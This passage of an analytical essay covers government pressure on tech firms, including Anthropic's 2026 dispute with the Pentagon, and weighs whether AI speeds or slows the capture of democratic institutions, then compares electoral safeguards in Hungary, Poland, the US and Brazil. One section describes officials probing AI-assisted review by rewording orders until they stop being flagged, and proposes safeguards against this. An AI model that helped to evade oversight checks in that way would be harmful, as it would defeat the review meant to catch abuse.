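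Governments can also throttle a service, slowing it until people can hardly use it. Two days before Turkey's election of May 2023, Twitter restricted four accounts and 409 posts inside the country. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the alternative was to have the whole service throttled. His concern was reasonable, since throttling would have kept voters from seeing far more than 409 posts. But when Wikipedia faced a similar choice in 2017, it refused to remove the articles Turkey objected to. Turkey blocked the site for almost three years, until the Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression.

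Governments can also threaten a company's income. A Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles, about $98 million, in December 2021 for failing to delete banned content. In May 2025 Trump threatened a 25 percent tariff on iPhones made outside the United States. That July, American regulators approved the sale of the media company Paramount three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a television interview. Paramount said the settlement and the sale were unrelated.

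India has made takedown demands routine. Through a government portal called Sahyog, officials in many agencies and police forces can send removal notices directly to companies, which risk losing their legal protection for users' posts if they ignore them. X, formerly Twitter, argued that the portal bypassed an older procedure that requires written reasons and review by a committee. Court papers showed that officials had ordered X to remove about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge in September 2025, partly because India's constitution guarantees free speech only to citizens and X is a foreign company. X said it would appeal.

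In the United States, a request from Attorney General Pam Bondi was enough to get Apple to remove ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people report immigration agents nearby. Apple removed it on 2 October 2025, the day she demanded it. Officials said the app endangered agents, and the FBI said that a gunman who attacked an immigration office in Dallas had searched for such apps. No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned tariffs. The developer sued Bondi and other officials that December, arguing that they had coerced Apple.

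Companies' transparency reports give some idea of how often they comply with government demands. Apple reported removing 1,474 apps at governments' request in 2022, 1,435 of them in China. The news site Rest of World found that Twitter fully complied with 808 of the 971 government demands it recorded in Musk's first six months as owner, or 83 percent, compared with about half in the year before. These figures cover formal demands, so they are likely to miss phone calls from officials and posts that companies remove because they expect such a call.

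### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department was about the company's own product, its Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats the main facts as undisputed, Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means or see what the department asked its models to do.

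In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

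The department argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces use what they buy. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes the department's spokesman saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions should have blocked little that the department wanted to do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also raised a practical worry, saying that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

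"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and secret programmes seldom reach the courts. American agencies, for example, have bought location data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would need to get it from a phone company. A contract that bans mass surveillance could prohibit such purchases even if the law allows them, so the two sides disagreed about substance as well as wording.

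### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

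Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the military six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. Agencies from the Treasury to NASA began removing Claude within days. Formal letters followed on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

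Anthropic's rivals were willing to supply the department. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems. It allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract cited existing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and that OpenAI would keep its own safety controls. Amodei called these controls "safety theater" in a message to staff. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause barring intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard earlier that week. The department was willing to write surveillance limits into OpenAI's contract, so the content of Anthropic's terms alone is a less convincing explanation for its punishment.

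### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
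| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August 2026 | Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had done so without first giving it a hearing. The government had officially justified the measures with a four-page memo, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

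The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. In its order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war. In September it upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority took "manipulate" to cover training a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would build in further restrictions.

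The courts disagreed most directly about retaliation. The Washington majority held that the contract dispute had caused the ban, since the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety for years. That tolerance is a good reason to think general advocacy was not the cause, but it is less convincing as a reason to rule out Anthropic's criticism of the department itself in early 2026. Michael's memo cites both that criticism and the contract terms, so both probably mattered.

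Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

The September ruling leaves the Pentagon free to remove Claude and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's injunction against the wider bans also stands, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

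That morning Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Those limits are broader than the two described in Lin's ruling. Michael also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

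### When companies resist

Money explains some of these decisions, but not all. Wikipedia had no advertising income to lose in Turkey, but Anthropic resisted even though it estimated that the full set of punishments could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least twenty times the value of its contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win in court. Anthropic also benefited in some ways from resisting, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

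Legal protection helped Anthropic get an injunction within a month of Trump's order. Google's executive in Moscow had no comparable remedy. But Apple had First Amendment protection and more money than almost any company in the world, and it still removed ICEBlock in a day. In 2016, Apple had refused a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, arguing that the software required would endanger all its customers. Apple resisted then perhaps because it was defending its own product, whereas ICEBlock belonged to somebody else. If so, companies will protect their own products more dependably than their users' speech.

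Staff can also push a company to resist. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although OpenAI had just taken a Pentagon contract. Forethought suggests that AI researchers from different companies form a coalition and each pledge to boycott certain uses. This could work better than protests at one employer, because a rival would struggle to take over the work if its own researchers had made the same pledge.

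Rivals took over after most of these refusals. Palantir and others continued the work on Maven, and the FBI paid another company to open the iPhone. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. When somebody else can do the work, refusal mostly delays it, as in the Adams case, where another prosecutor signed. The six-month phase-out shows that the delay can be substantial when the government already depends on the product.

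### Who elected the company?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said the decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". The complaint deserves a serious answer because a few executives, whom voters could not remove, had decided what a democracy's armed forces could do with an important tool.

Brazil's dispute with X shows how damaging a company's refusal can be. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who later oversaw the case against Bolsonaro, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law required X to have a representative, so on 30 August Moraes suspended the platform nationwide, and a five-judge panel unanimously upheld the decision. He also froze the accounts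 of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover X's fines. Starlink at first refused to block X but gave in after the telecoms regulator warned it could lose its licence.

More than 20 million people lost access to X for over five weeks. It returned on 8 October after blocking the accounts, paying about $5 million in fines and appointing a representative. Some criticisms of Moraes were fair. His orders were often secret and blocked whole accounts rather than particular posts, and he threatened ordinary users with large daily fines for bypassing the ban. But X was defying a court that the executive did not control and that was investigating an attempt to overturn an election. The year before, Musk had accepted restrictions in Turkey that benefited the government. People who want to protect democracy could not safely rely on him to decide which government orders to resist.

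The rule suggested earlier for officials also separates these cases fairly well. Anthropic declined openly, gave its reasons, took the dispute to court and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. X refused to obey the orders while they were in force. The government can get a tool elsewhere if one company won't supply it, but only X could restrict the channel it controlled. Anthropic's position would be harder to defend if it secretly changed a model the armed forces already relied on. The government feared this, but Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

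### Laws that would make resistance less personal

A statute limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind every supplier. It would also answer Hegseth's objection, because elected legislators would have set the limits. Forethought proposes stopping agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine how the military uses AI.

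Congress could also let the government stop buying from a company without letting it punish that company. It could limit section 4713 to hostile conduct, as in section 3252, and state that an openly disclosed restriction is not a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it could not use the label to drive away Anthropic's other customers. This would work only if contractors knew exactly what a designation covers. National Law Review notes that some may drop Anthropic entirely because they can't tell whether the current ban covers their accounting software.

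The most useful rule for app stores and social networks would require officials to put removal demands in writing. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires orders against illegal content to cite a legal basis and give reasons. American law forbids officials to coerce a company into suppressing speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court ruled that people who said the Biden administration had pressed social networks to remove their posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A public record of each demand would make such cases easier to prove, whichever party was in office.

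Users would also depend less on one company's willingness to resist pressure if they could get apps elsewhere. ICEBlock existed only for the iPhone, so Apple's decision to remove it ended new downloads. Android users in Russia could still install Navalny's app from a file after Google removed it from its store. Since March 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, although Apple still checks the apps they offer. With more app stores, a government would have to pressure several companies, some of which might have no staff in the country to threaten.

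## Would AI speed up or slow down the capture of institutions?

Hegseth punished Anthropic three days after giving it an ultimatum. A judge took another month to suspend the punishment and six months to rule on it. Executives already move faster than the courts that check them, and AI could widen the gap. But much of the time it takes to capture a country's institutions is spent waiting for elections, votes and vacancies, and AI can't make a judge's term end sooner.

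### Work and waiting

The table divides each stage of the usual capture sequence into work that AI could speed up and events the leader has to wait for.

| Stage | Work AI could speed up | What the leader waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Win an obedient majority | Writing and targeting campaign messages | An election, then members' votes |
| Change the highest court | Drafting the law, researching candidates | A vote in parliament, a vacancy |
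| Take over the civil service and prosecution | Reviewing staff records, sorting applicants, writing dismissal letters | The end of fixed terms and notice periods |
| Control the press | Searching articles and accounts for grounds to sue or fine | A licence to expire, an owner to sell |
| Tilt elections | Drawing districts, comparing voter rolls | The next election |

AI could save the most time in the civil service, where a purge can involve thousands of files. It could save very little at the highest court, because there are few judges to select. Hungary's Constitutional Court has fifteen judges, so a government needs only eight loyal ones for a majority and can find them without AI.

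A captured majority can also shorten the wait, but it does so by voting. Once a government has the votes, drafting seldom delays it. El Salvador's assembly replaced the constitutional judges on its first day. In Hungary, President Sulyok lost his office four weeks after Magyar's government published the amendment that removed him.

Suppose that capture takes 96 months, roughly what Lindberg estimated for Serbia, and that half of this is administrative work. If AI does that half ten times faster, it takes 4.8 months instead of 48. The other 48 months don't change, so capture takes 52.8 months in total, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if the administrative work took no time, capture would be only twice as fast, an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

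The one-half is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Administrative share of the 96 months | Time with AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.7 months | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 52.8 months | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 26.9 months | 3.6 times |

The example also assumes that the leader completes one stage at a time. Real governments overlap the stages, as Fidesz did, and finishing paperwork early saves no time if the next step has to wait two years for a vacancy.

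But even a modest time saving can matter a great deal if it lets a leader finish before an election. A leader with a four-year term whose plan takes 60 months has to win re-election to finish it. If half of the plan is administrative and AI makes that half ten times faster, the plan takes 33 months, and he can finish it before he faces voters again.

### The case for acceleration

If AI does more of a government's work, its leader has fewer people to persuade. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies this to the American presidency. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, found the federal bureaucracy very hard to govern because nobody can supervise millions of employees. He says the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026). An AI system in every agency could apply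 the president's preferences to each decision, giving the president control that no predecessor has had.

Rozenshtein's best figure comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, which he says lets 20 people do what used to take 2,000. But analysing video is very different from deciding which officials to dismiss or which charities to audit, and he describes his argument as forward-looking. Even in China, control still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*.

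A second argument is that the executive will have better tools than the institutions meant to check it. Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy argues this in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*. A few parliaments have begun to use AI to transcribe debates, help draft amendments and sort through public submissions. The American executive branch listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, and had deployed or was piloting 1,818 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used an AI application at least several times a week.

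These figures show that the executive uses AI widely, but not that it has gained power over Congress. A tool that books meetings counts the same as one that picks audit targets. Better software would also do little for a legislature that can't get the documents it needs. Rozenshtein points out that Congress depends on the executive for classified information and that its staff lack the expertise to evaluate military AI. A captured majority doesn't want to ask for information in the first place. The gap in tools therefore matters most to opposition members and audit offices, who want to ask but have few staff.

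The third argument is that the executive will finish acting before a court can stop it. Suppose an agency wants to cancel 10,000 grants, and a court needs 14 days to issue a temporary order. If staff need 60 days to process the cancellations, they will have cancelled about 2,300 grants when the order arrives. If AI cuts the job to six days, they will have cancelled all 10,000.

Legal delays have already weakened courts without AI, as they did in the cases of the dismissed American workers and Hungary's retired judges. These delays matter less for grants, which an agency can restore in a day, than for jobs. Legislators could protect people by requiring a fixed waiting period before a serious decision takes effect. In the grants example, a 30-day period would give the court time to act however fast the agency worked.

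A president could also avoid some of the waiting by declaring an emergency. Rozenshtein expects AI to make cyberattacks so frequent that emergencies, which used to end, become permanent. He notes that more than 40 national emergencies are already in force in the United States and that courts have usually, though not always, deferred to presidents in such cases. History supports his point about courts, but his claim about permanent emergencies is still a prediction.

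### The case for slowing down

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI could make dictators worse at governing. MediaPost quotes their claim that it can harm autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". Officials in an autocracy often doctor figures that affect their careers. A system trained on those figures will reproduce the errors, which can grow because few people dare to criticise the system. A ruler who relies on it may think he is popular until protests begin.

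*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) later described these as "plausibility claims" and pointed to stronger evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. He found that the model had what he calls an authoritarian data problem. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the model has few examples of real dissent to learn from.

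Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that censorship AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a government needs it most. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a good deal, so free countries were supplying data that the censors lacked. This help is limited because people abroad don't talk quite as people in China would if they could speak freely. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to get past the filters.

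Yang's study is the best evidence for the slowing argument, but it tested censorship rather than rulers' decisions, and it comes from a country where the party captured the institutions long ago. A leader in the first years of backsliding still has honest pollsters, a critical press and opponents who say what they think, and he will lose the information they provide only as he gains control. The data problem may therefore do little to delay the capture of a state, though it may make the state less stable afterward.

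Brittle AI systems could also slow the capture of institutions. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the system flags so many innocent people that they become angry, but if it is too high, the system misses real opponents. If people check each alert, the system loses the speed that made it attractive. Better software doesn't remove the dilemma, because dissidents are rare and change their behaviour once they know what the system flags.

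Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic health codes, which rated each person's risk by colour. A red code could confine someone at home. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, and in December the government abruptly dropped most restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing "threshold whiplash". The term is useful, but the economic cost of the lockdowns and the spread of the virus also pushed the government to change course.

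They accept that AI works much better at identifying people the state already knows about than at finding unknown threats among millions. This weakens the argument as it applies to capturing institutions. A leader who wants to control a court, a prosecution service or a newspaper already knows who runs it, so he doesn't have to predict anything. Brittleness is more likely to slow him down when he acts against large groups, as when the American government had to restore thousands of foreign students' records in 2025.

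The third argument is that opponents can use the same tools. A small legal charity could use a language model to read a 900-page regulation and draft a challenge overnight. George and Klaus give examples of technical work that civic groups already do, such as Amnesty International's kit for checking phones for spyware and Doublethink Lab's mapping of Chinese propaganda. These examples show that such groups can use technology well, but not that AI has yet slowed a government down.

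Opponents can use AI to file lawsuits sooner, but they still have to wait for a judge, and the wait may get longer if everyone files more lawsuits. The executive can often act first and defend itself later, in which case it benefits from the delay. Delay works against the executive when it needs a court's permission before it can act, as it did to obtain the states' voter rolls. Schneier on Security's *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) also predicts that AI will arrive first where public oversight is weakest. If so, the executive will often have used a tool for some time before its opponents know what to challenge.

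### What a new government inherits

Peterson's paper on political turnover combines both arguments in a formal model. A government that wants AI to help decide cases has to be able to defend the results. Peterson argues that it will therefore set thresholds, require standard reasons and keep records, so that every proposed action either passes review or is flagged. These rules make decisions traceable, but they also keep the line between passing and failing stable enough that a later government can learn it by trial and error.

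Suppose each version of an abusive rule has a 2 percent chance of passing and lasting long enough to do harm. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of ten attempts would cut that to 18 percent.

In the model, *x* is the share of official activity that goes through AI-assisted review and *s* is how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and *η* measures how easily insiders can exploit the system despite the safeguards. Leaving out the risks that exist without AI, the chance that democracy fails once an autocrat takes office is:

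*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)·e^(−*ηxs*)

Standardisation lowers *F*₀ but raises *ηxs*, so the total can rise or fall. The table illustrates this with invented inputs. The chance of open abuse falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as Peterson assumes. *ηx* is 0.5 where government uses AI review widely and 0.1 where it does so narrowly.

| Standardisation (*s*) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
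| Open abuse succeeds | 60% | 34% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Abuse that passes review succeeds, wide use | 0% | 12% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| Either succeeds, wide use | 60% | 42% | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| Either succeeds, narrow use | 60% | 35% | 19% | 11% | 10% |

When governments use AI widely, standardisation helps up to a point and then does harm, whereas with narrow use it keeps helping until it is almost complete. But governments can't easily combine wide use with loose standards, because officials would have to examine too many uncertain cases by hand. The pressure to save money by using more AI therefore also pushes governments towards more standardisation.

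Peterson suggests that agencies limit how many versions of a proposal political appointees may submit, keep the people who review proposals separate from those who carry them out, and give outsiders a quick way to reverse a bad decision. He thinks agencies should keep these safeguards even after a crisis has passed, because he expects later democratic governments to dismantle only part of a system they depend on every day.

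The paper has no data, and its main result depends on the assumed shapes of the curves. Peterson concedes that clearer rules might shrink the grey area in which an abusive act can look lawful. If they shrink it fast enough, the harmful effect of standardisation disappears. The mechanism matters most to a leader who still has to get past reviewers. Orbán, with a two-thirds majority in parliament, could change the rules instead of learning how to satisfy them. Law and Justice in Poland could not amend the constitution, so it would have had more use for a system that learned how to satisfy the rules.

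### Why did the United States decline so fast in 2025?

The American score fell about as far in one year as Hungary's did in four, and federal agencies were adopting AI during that year. At least three explanations other than AI could together account for the speed of the American decline.

Congress hardly resisted, since the president's party controlled both chambers. Trump's allies also had four years to prepare. They could revive Schedule F, and in 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a plan of about 900 pages for the next Republican president. And the courts had become more sympathetic to presidential control. Bhagwat and Brownstein's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* describes how the Supreme Court's conservative majority has been adopting the theory that the president alone must control everything the executive branch does.

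The timing also gives little support to the acceleration argument. The White House budget office told agencies to speed up their use of AI in April 2025. By then the administration had dismissed thousands of recently hired staff and ordered agencies to open their databases to one another. Some officials were reportedly using AI before April, so it may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to have determined how fast the administration moved. El Salvador's assembly moved even faster in 2021, before language models were in general use.

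A better test would compare agencies under the same president, because they share the same Congress, courts and plans. Researchers could measure how long each agency takes to carry out an order, before and after a change of government. Suppose the average falls from 40 days to 10 in agencies that use AI for the work and from 40 to 25 in those that don't. Politics and planning would explain the 15-day drop common to both groups, and AI could explain the additional 15-day drop in the agencies that use it.

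The agencies being compared would have to be alike in other ways. If the most loyal ones adopted AI first, they might have been faster even without it. The best agencies to compare would therefore be those that got the software early for a reason unrelated to loyalty, such as an old contract running out. Researchers should also check steps that AI can't shorten, such as Senate votes. If those sped up as much as the paperwork did, politics would be a more likely cause than AI.

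Peterson's model predicts that after a change of government, actions that pass internal review but provoke public challenges will become more common where AI review is widespread and officials can see its feedback. The effect should be weaker where AI only advises. The clearest evidence would be a series of drafts in which officials reworded the same order until the system stopped flagging it. The federal list of 3,611 AI uses could help researchers choose which agencies to examine, but they would also need the rejected drafts, which an agency has little reason to keep unless the law requires it.

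## Which safeguards held against captured majorities

In 2026, voters in Hungary and the United States ended two executives' control of legislatures that had barely restrained them. Whether a safeguard lasts until such an election depends partly on whether the majority can repeal it, whether the executive appoints the people who apply it, and whether it requires anyone to act courageously.

| Safeguard | Could the majority repeal it? | Did the executive appoint those who applied it? | Did it work without courage? |
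|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's 2026 election | Yes | At the top, but not in polling stations | Mostly |
| Poland's proportional elections | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Elections run by US states | Only in part | No | Not always |
| Brazil's electoral court, 2022 | No | Two of seven judges, from other judges' lists | No |
| US Supreme Court on tariffs | Yes, by authorising them | Three of nine justices, for life | Mostly |

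Safeguards faced a harder test in Hungary than in Poland, the United States or Brazil, because only Hungary's government could amend the constitution whenever it liked. The Polish and American governments had ordinary legislative majorities, and Jair Bolsonaro never controlled Brazil's Congress.

### How Fidesz lost under its own rules

Hungarians cast two votes, one for a district candidate and one for a party list. The candidate with the most votes wins the district's seat, even without a majority. Orbán's 2011 reform raised the share of seats filled this way from about 46 to 53 percent, according to ČT24's *Orbán v průzkumech prohrává. Pomoci mu může volební systém, který sám upravil*. Peter Gál, an academic in Bratislava, told the broadcaster that an opposition party needed to lead by at least four points to win. One reason was that urban districts had 10,000 to 20,000 more voters than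 districts that usually backed Fidesz.

Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote and Fidesz won 38.6 percent, according to XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026). These figures include postal votes, which went overwhelmingly to Fidesz. Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts, and Fidesz won the other 10.

The district map probably made the collapse steeper. ČT24 also reports Scheppele's view that Orbán's government had concentrated opposition voters in large districts and spread its own supporters across many districts. A party that does this wins many seats by modest margins, so it can lose them all at once in a big swing. Suppose a party with half the national vote draws ten equal districts so that it has 57 percent in eight of them and 22 percent in two. It wins eight seats. If its share then falls by 8 percentage points in every district, it has 49 percent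 in the eight it held and, against a single opponent, loses all ten.

Tisza's district wins contributed more to its two-thirds majority in 2026 than the compensation for district winners' surplus votes, which Sadurski criticized. Tisza won 96 districts, so it needed only 37 of the 93 list seats to reach two-thirds. Political Capital found that it would have done so without the compensation, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

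*How Viktor Orbán Wins* (Scheppele 2022) argued that Orbán could use his majority to change the law and defeat any opposition strategy. He did change it again in December 2024, moving two districts out of Budapest. But he kept the bonus for the largest party, which had helped him in three elections, and some pollsters close to the government showed Fidesz ahead during the campaign. To protect himself against a heavy defeat, he would have had to give up seats he still expected to win.

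The electoral formula was not a safeguard, but it did not save Orbán either. The vote count held, and he conceded. Parties could send their own members to the committees that count votes in polling stations, so the government's appointees at the top did not control the count. The secret ballot also let millions of people reject the government without having to do so openly. Organising them took more courage than voting in secret. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report for campaigners, credits Magyar's visits to more than 700 towns and villages and some 2,500 local groups. Several older opposition parties also stood aside, which matters a great deal when the candidate with the most votes wins the seat.

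Tisza now benefits from the bonus. Sereg (2026) reports in *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit* that Magyar has promised new electoral rules, but that they would take a year and a half to two years.

### Poland: the veto that blocks repair

Law and Justice won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house in both 2015 and 2019, with 37.6 and 43.6 percent of the vote. Amending the constitution would have taken 307 votes if every member voted. Unlike Fidesz, the party could not rewrite the electoral system to close that gap, because Poland's constitution requires proportional elections to the lower house.

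In October 2023 Law and Justice again came first, with 35.4 percent of the vote, but three opposition groups together won 248 seats and formed a government under Donald Tusk. Law and Justice might well have stayed in power if Poland's electoral rules had rewarded the largest party as heavily as Hungary's do.

The same constitution has since obstructed Tusk. Parliament needs three-fifths of those voting to override a presidential veto, or 276 votes if everyone takes part. Law and Justice was 41 short of that in 2017, so President Andrzej Duda's vetoes of two judicial bills stood, although he signed revised versions of both that December. Tusk's coalition began 28 short. Duda remained president until August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had supported, has used the veto so freely that the magazine Social Europe calls his use "promiscuous". Tusk lacks all three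 things that the Polish commentator Sławomir Sierakowski, quoted in the magazine, says systemic change needs: a parliamentary supermajority, a cooperative president and an independent constitutional court.

A veto protects whatever law is in force when a president uses it. Law and Justice needed a willing president only while it was changing the courts, but Tusk needs one to change them back, and presidents serve five years whatever happens in parliament. A government in this position is tempted to bypass the law. In December 2023 Tusk's culture minister replaced the management of public television using his powers as the company's shareholder, although Law and Justice had given the power of appointment to a council it controlled. His critics had reason to object, but the alternative of leaving a party broadcaster in place until 2025 or later was unattractive.

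### Cities, states and their own officials

Polish mayors helped stop an improvised election in 2020. The government wanted to hold that May's presidential vote entirely by post because of the pandemic, and the post office sent local authorities an unsigned email asking for their voter lists. Many mayors refused. But the digital affairs ministry, which answered to the government, handed over data from the national population register, and courts later ruled that it had acted unlawfully. The leader of a junior coalition party also withheld his support, and the postal vote never took place.

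A city's independence is weaker when parliament controls its money. Budapest elected an opposition mayor, Gergely Karácsony, in 2019. Fidesz could not appoint his replacement, but it cut the local business tax and demanded a growing contribution to the national budget. Karácsony still used his office in 2025 to declare the banned Pride march a municipal event, which he argued needed no police permission.

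American states are better protected because the Constitution gives them powers of their own. They run elections under rules that Congress can partly change but the president can't. They raise most of their own revenue and command their own police. In 2025 Trump put National Guard troops under federal command and sent them to several cities against governors' wishes. That December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy them in Illinois, and about a week later he announced he was withdrawing them from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

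### Brazil's electoral court

In Brazil, judges run elections. Three of the seven members of the Superior Electoral Court come from the supreme court and two from another high court. The president appoints the other two, both lawyers, but only from lists that the supreme court draws up. Bolsonaro spent years attacking the electronic voting machines and wanted them to print paper records. An amendment to require this won 229 votes in the lower house in August 2021, 79 short of the three-fifths it needed.

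Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2022 was close, 50.9 percent to 49.1, but the electoral court announced the winner about three hours after the polls closed, which left little time for rumours to spread. Each voting machine prints its totals at the polling station, where party observers can copy them, so outsiders can check the national total. When Bolsonaro's party asked the court to annul votes from older machines, the court rejected the request and fined the party for bad faith.

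Brazil's electoral court depended on its judges' courage as well as its design. On the day of the 2022 presidential run-off, federal highway police stopped buses in regions that favoured Lula, and Alexandre de Moraes, who led the court, ordered the operations to end. A correct count would not have protected the result if the army's commander had supported Bolsonaro's decree to overturn it.

### The tariff ruling and what followed

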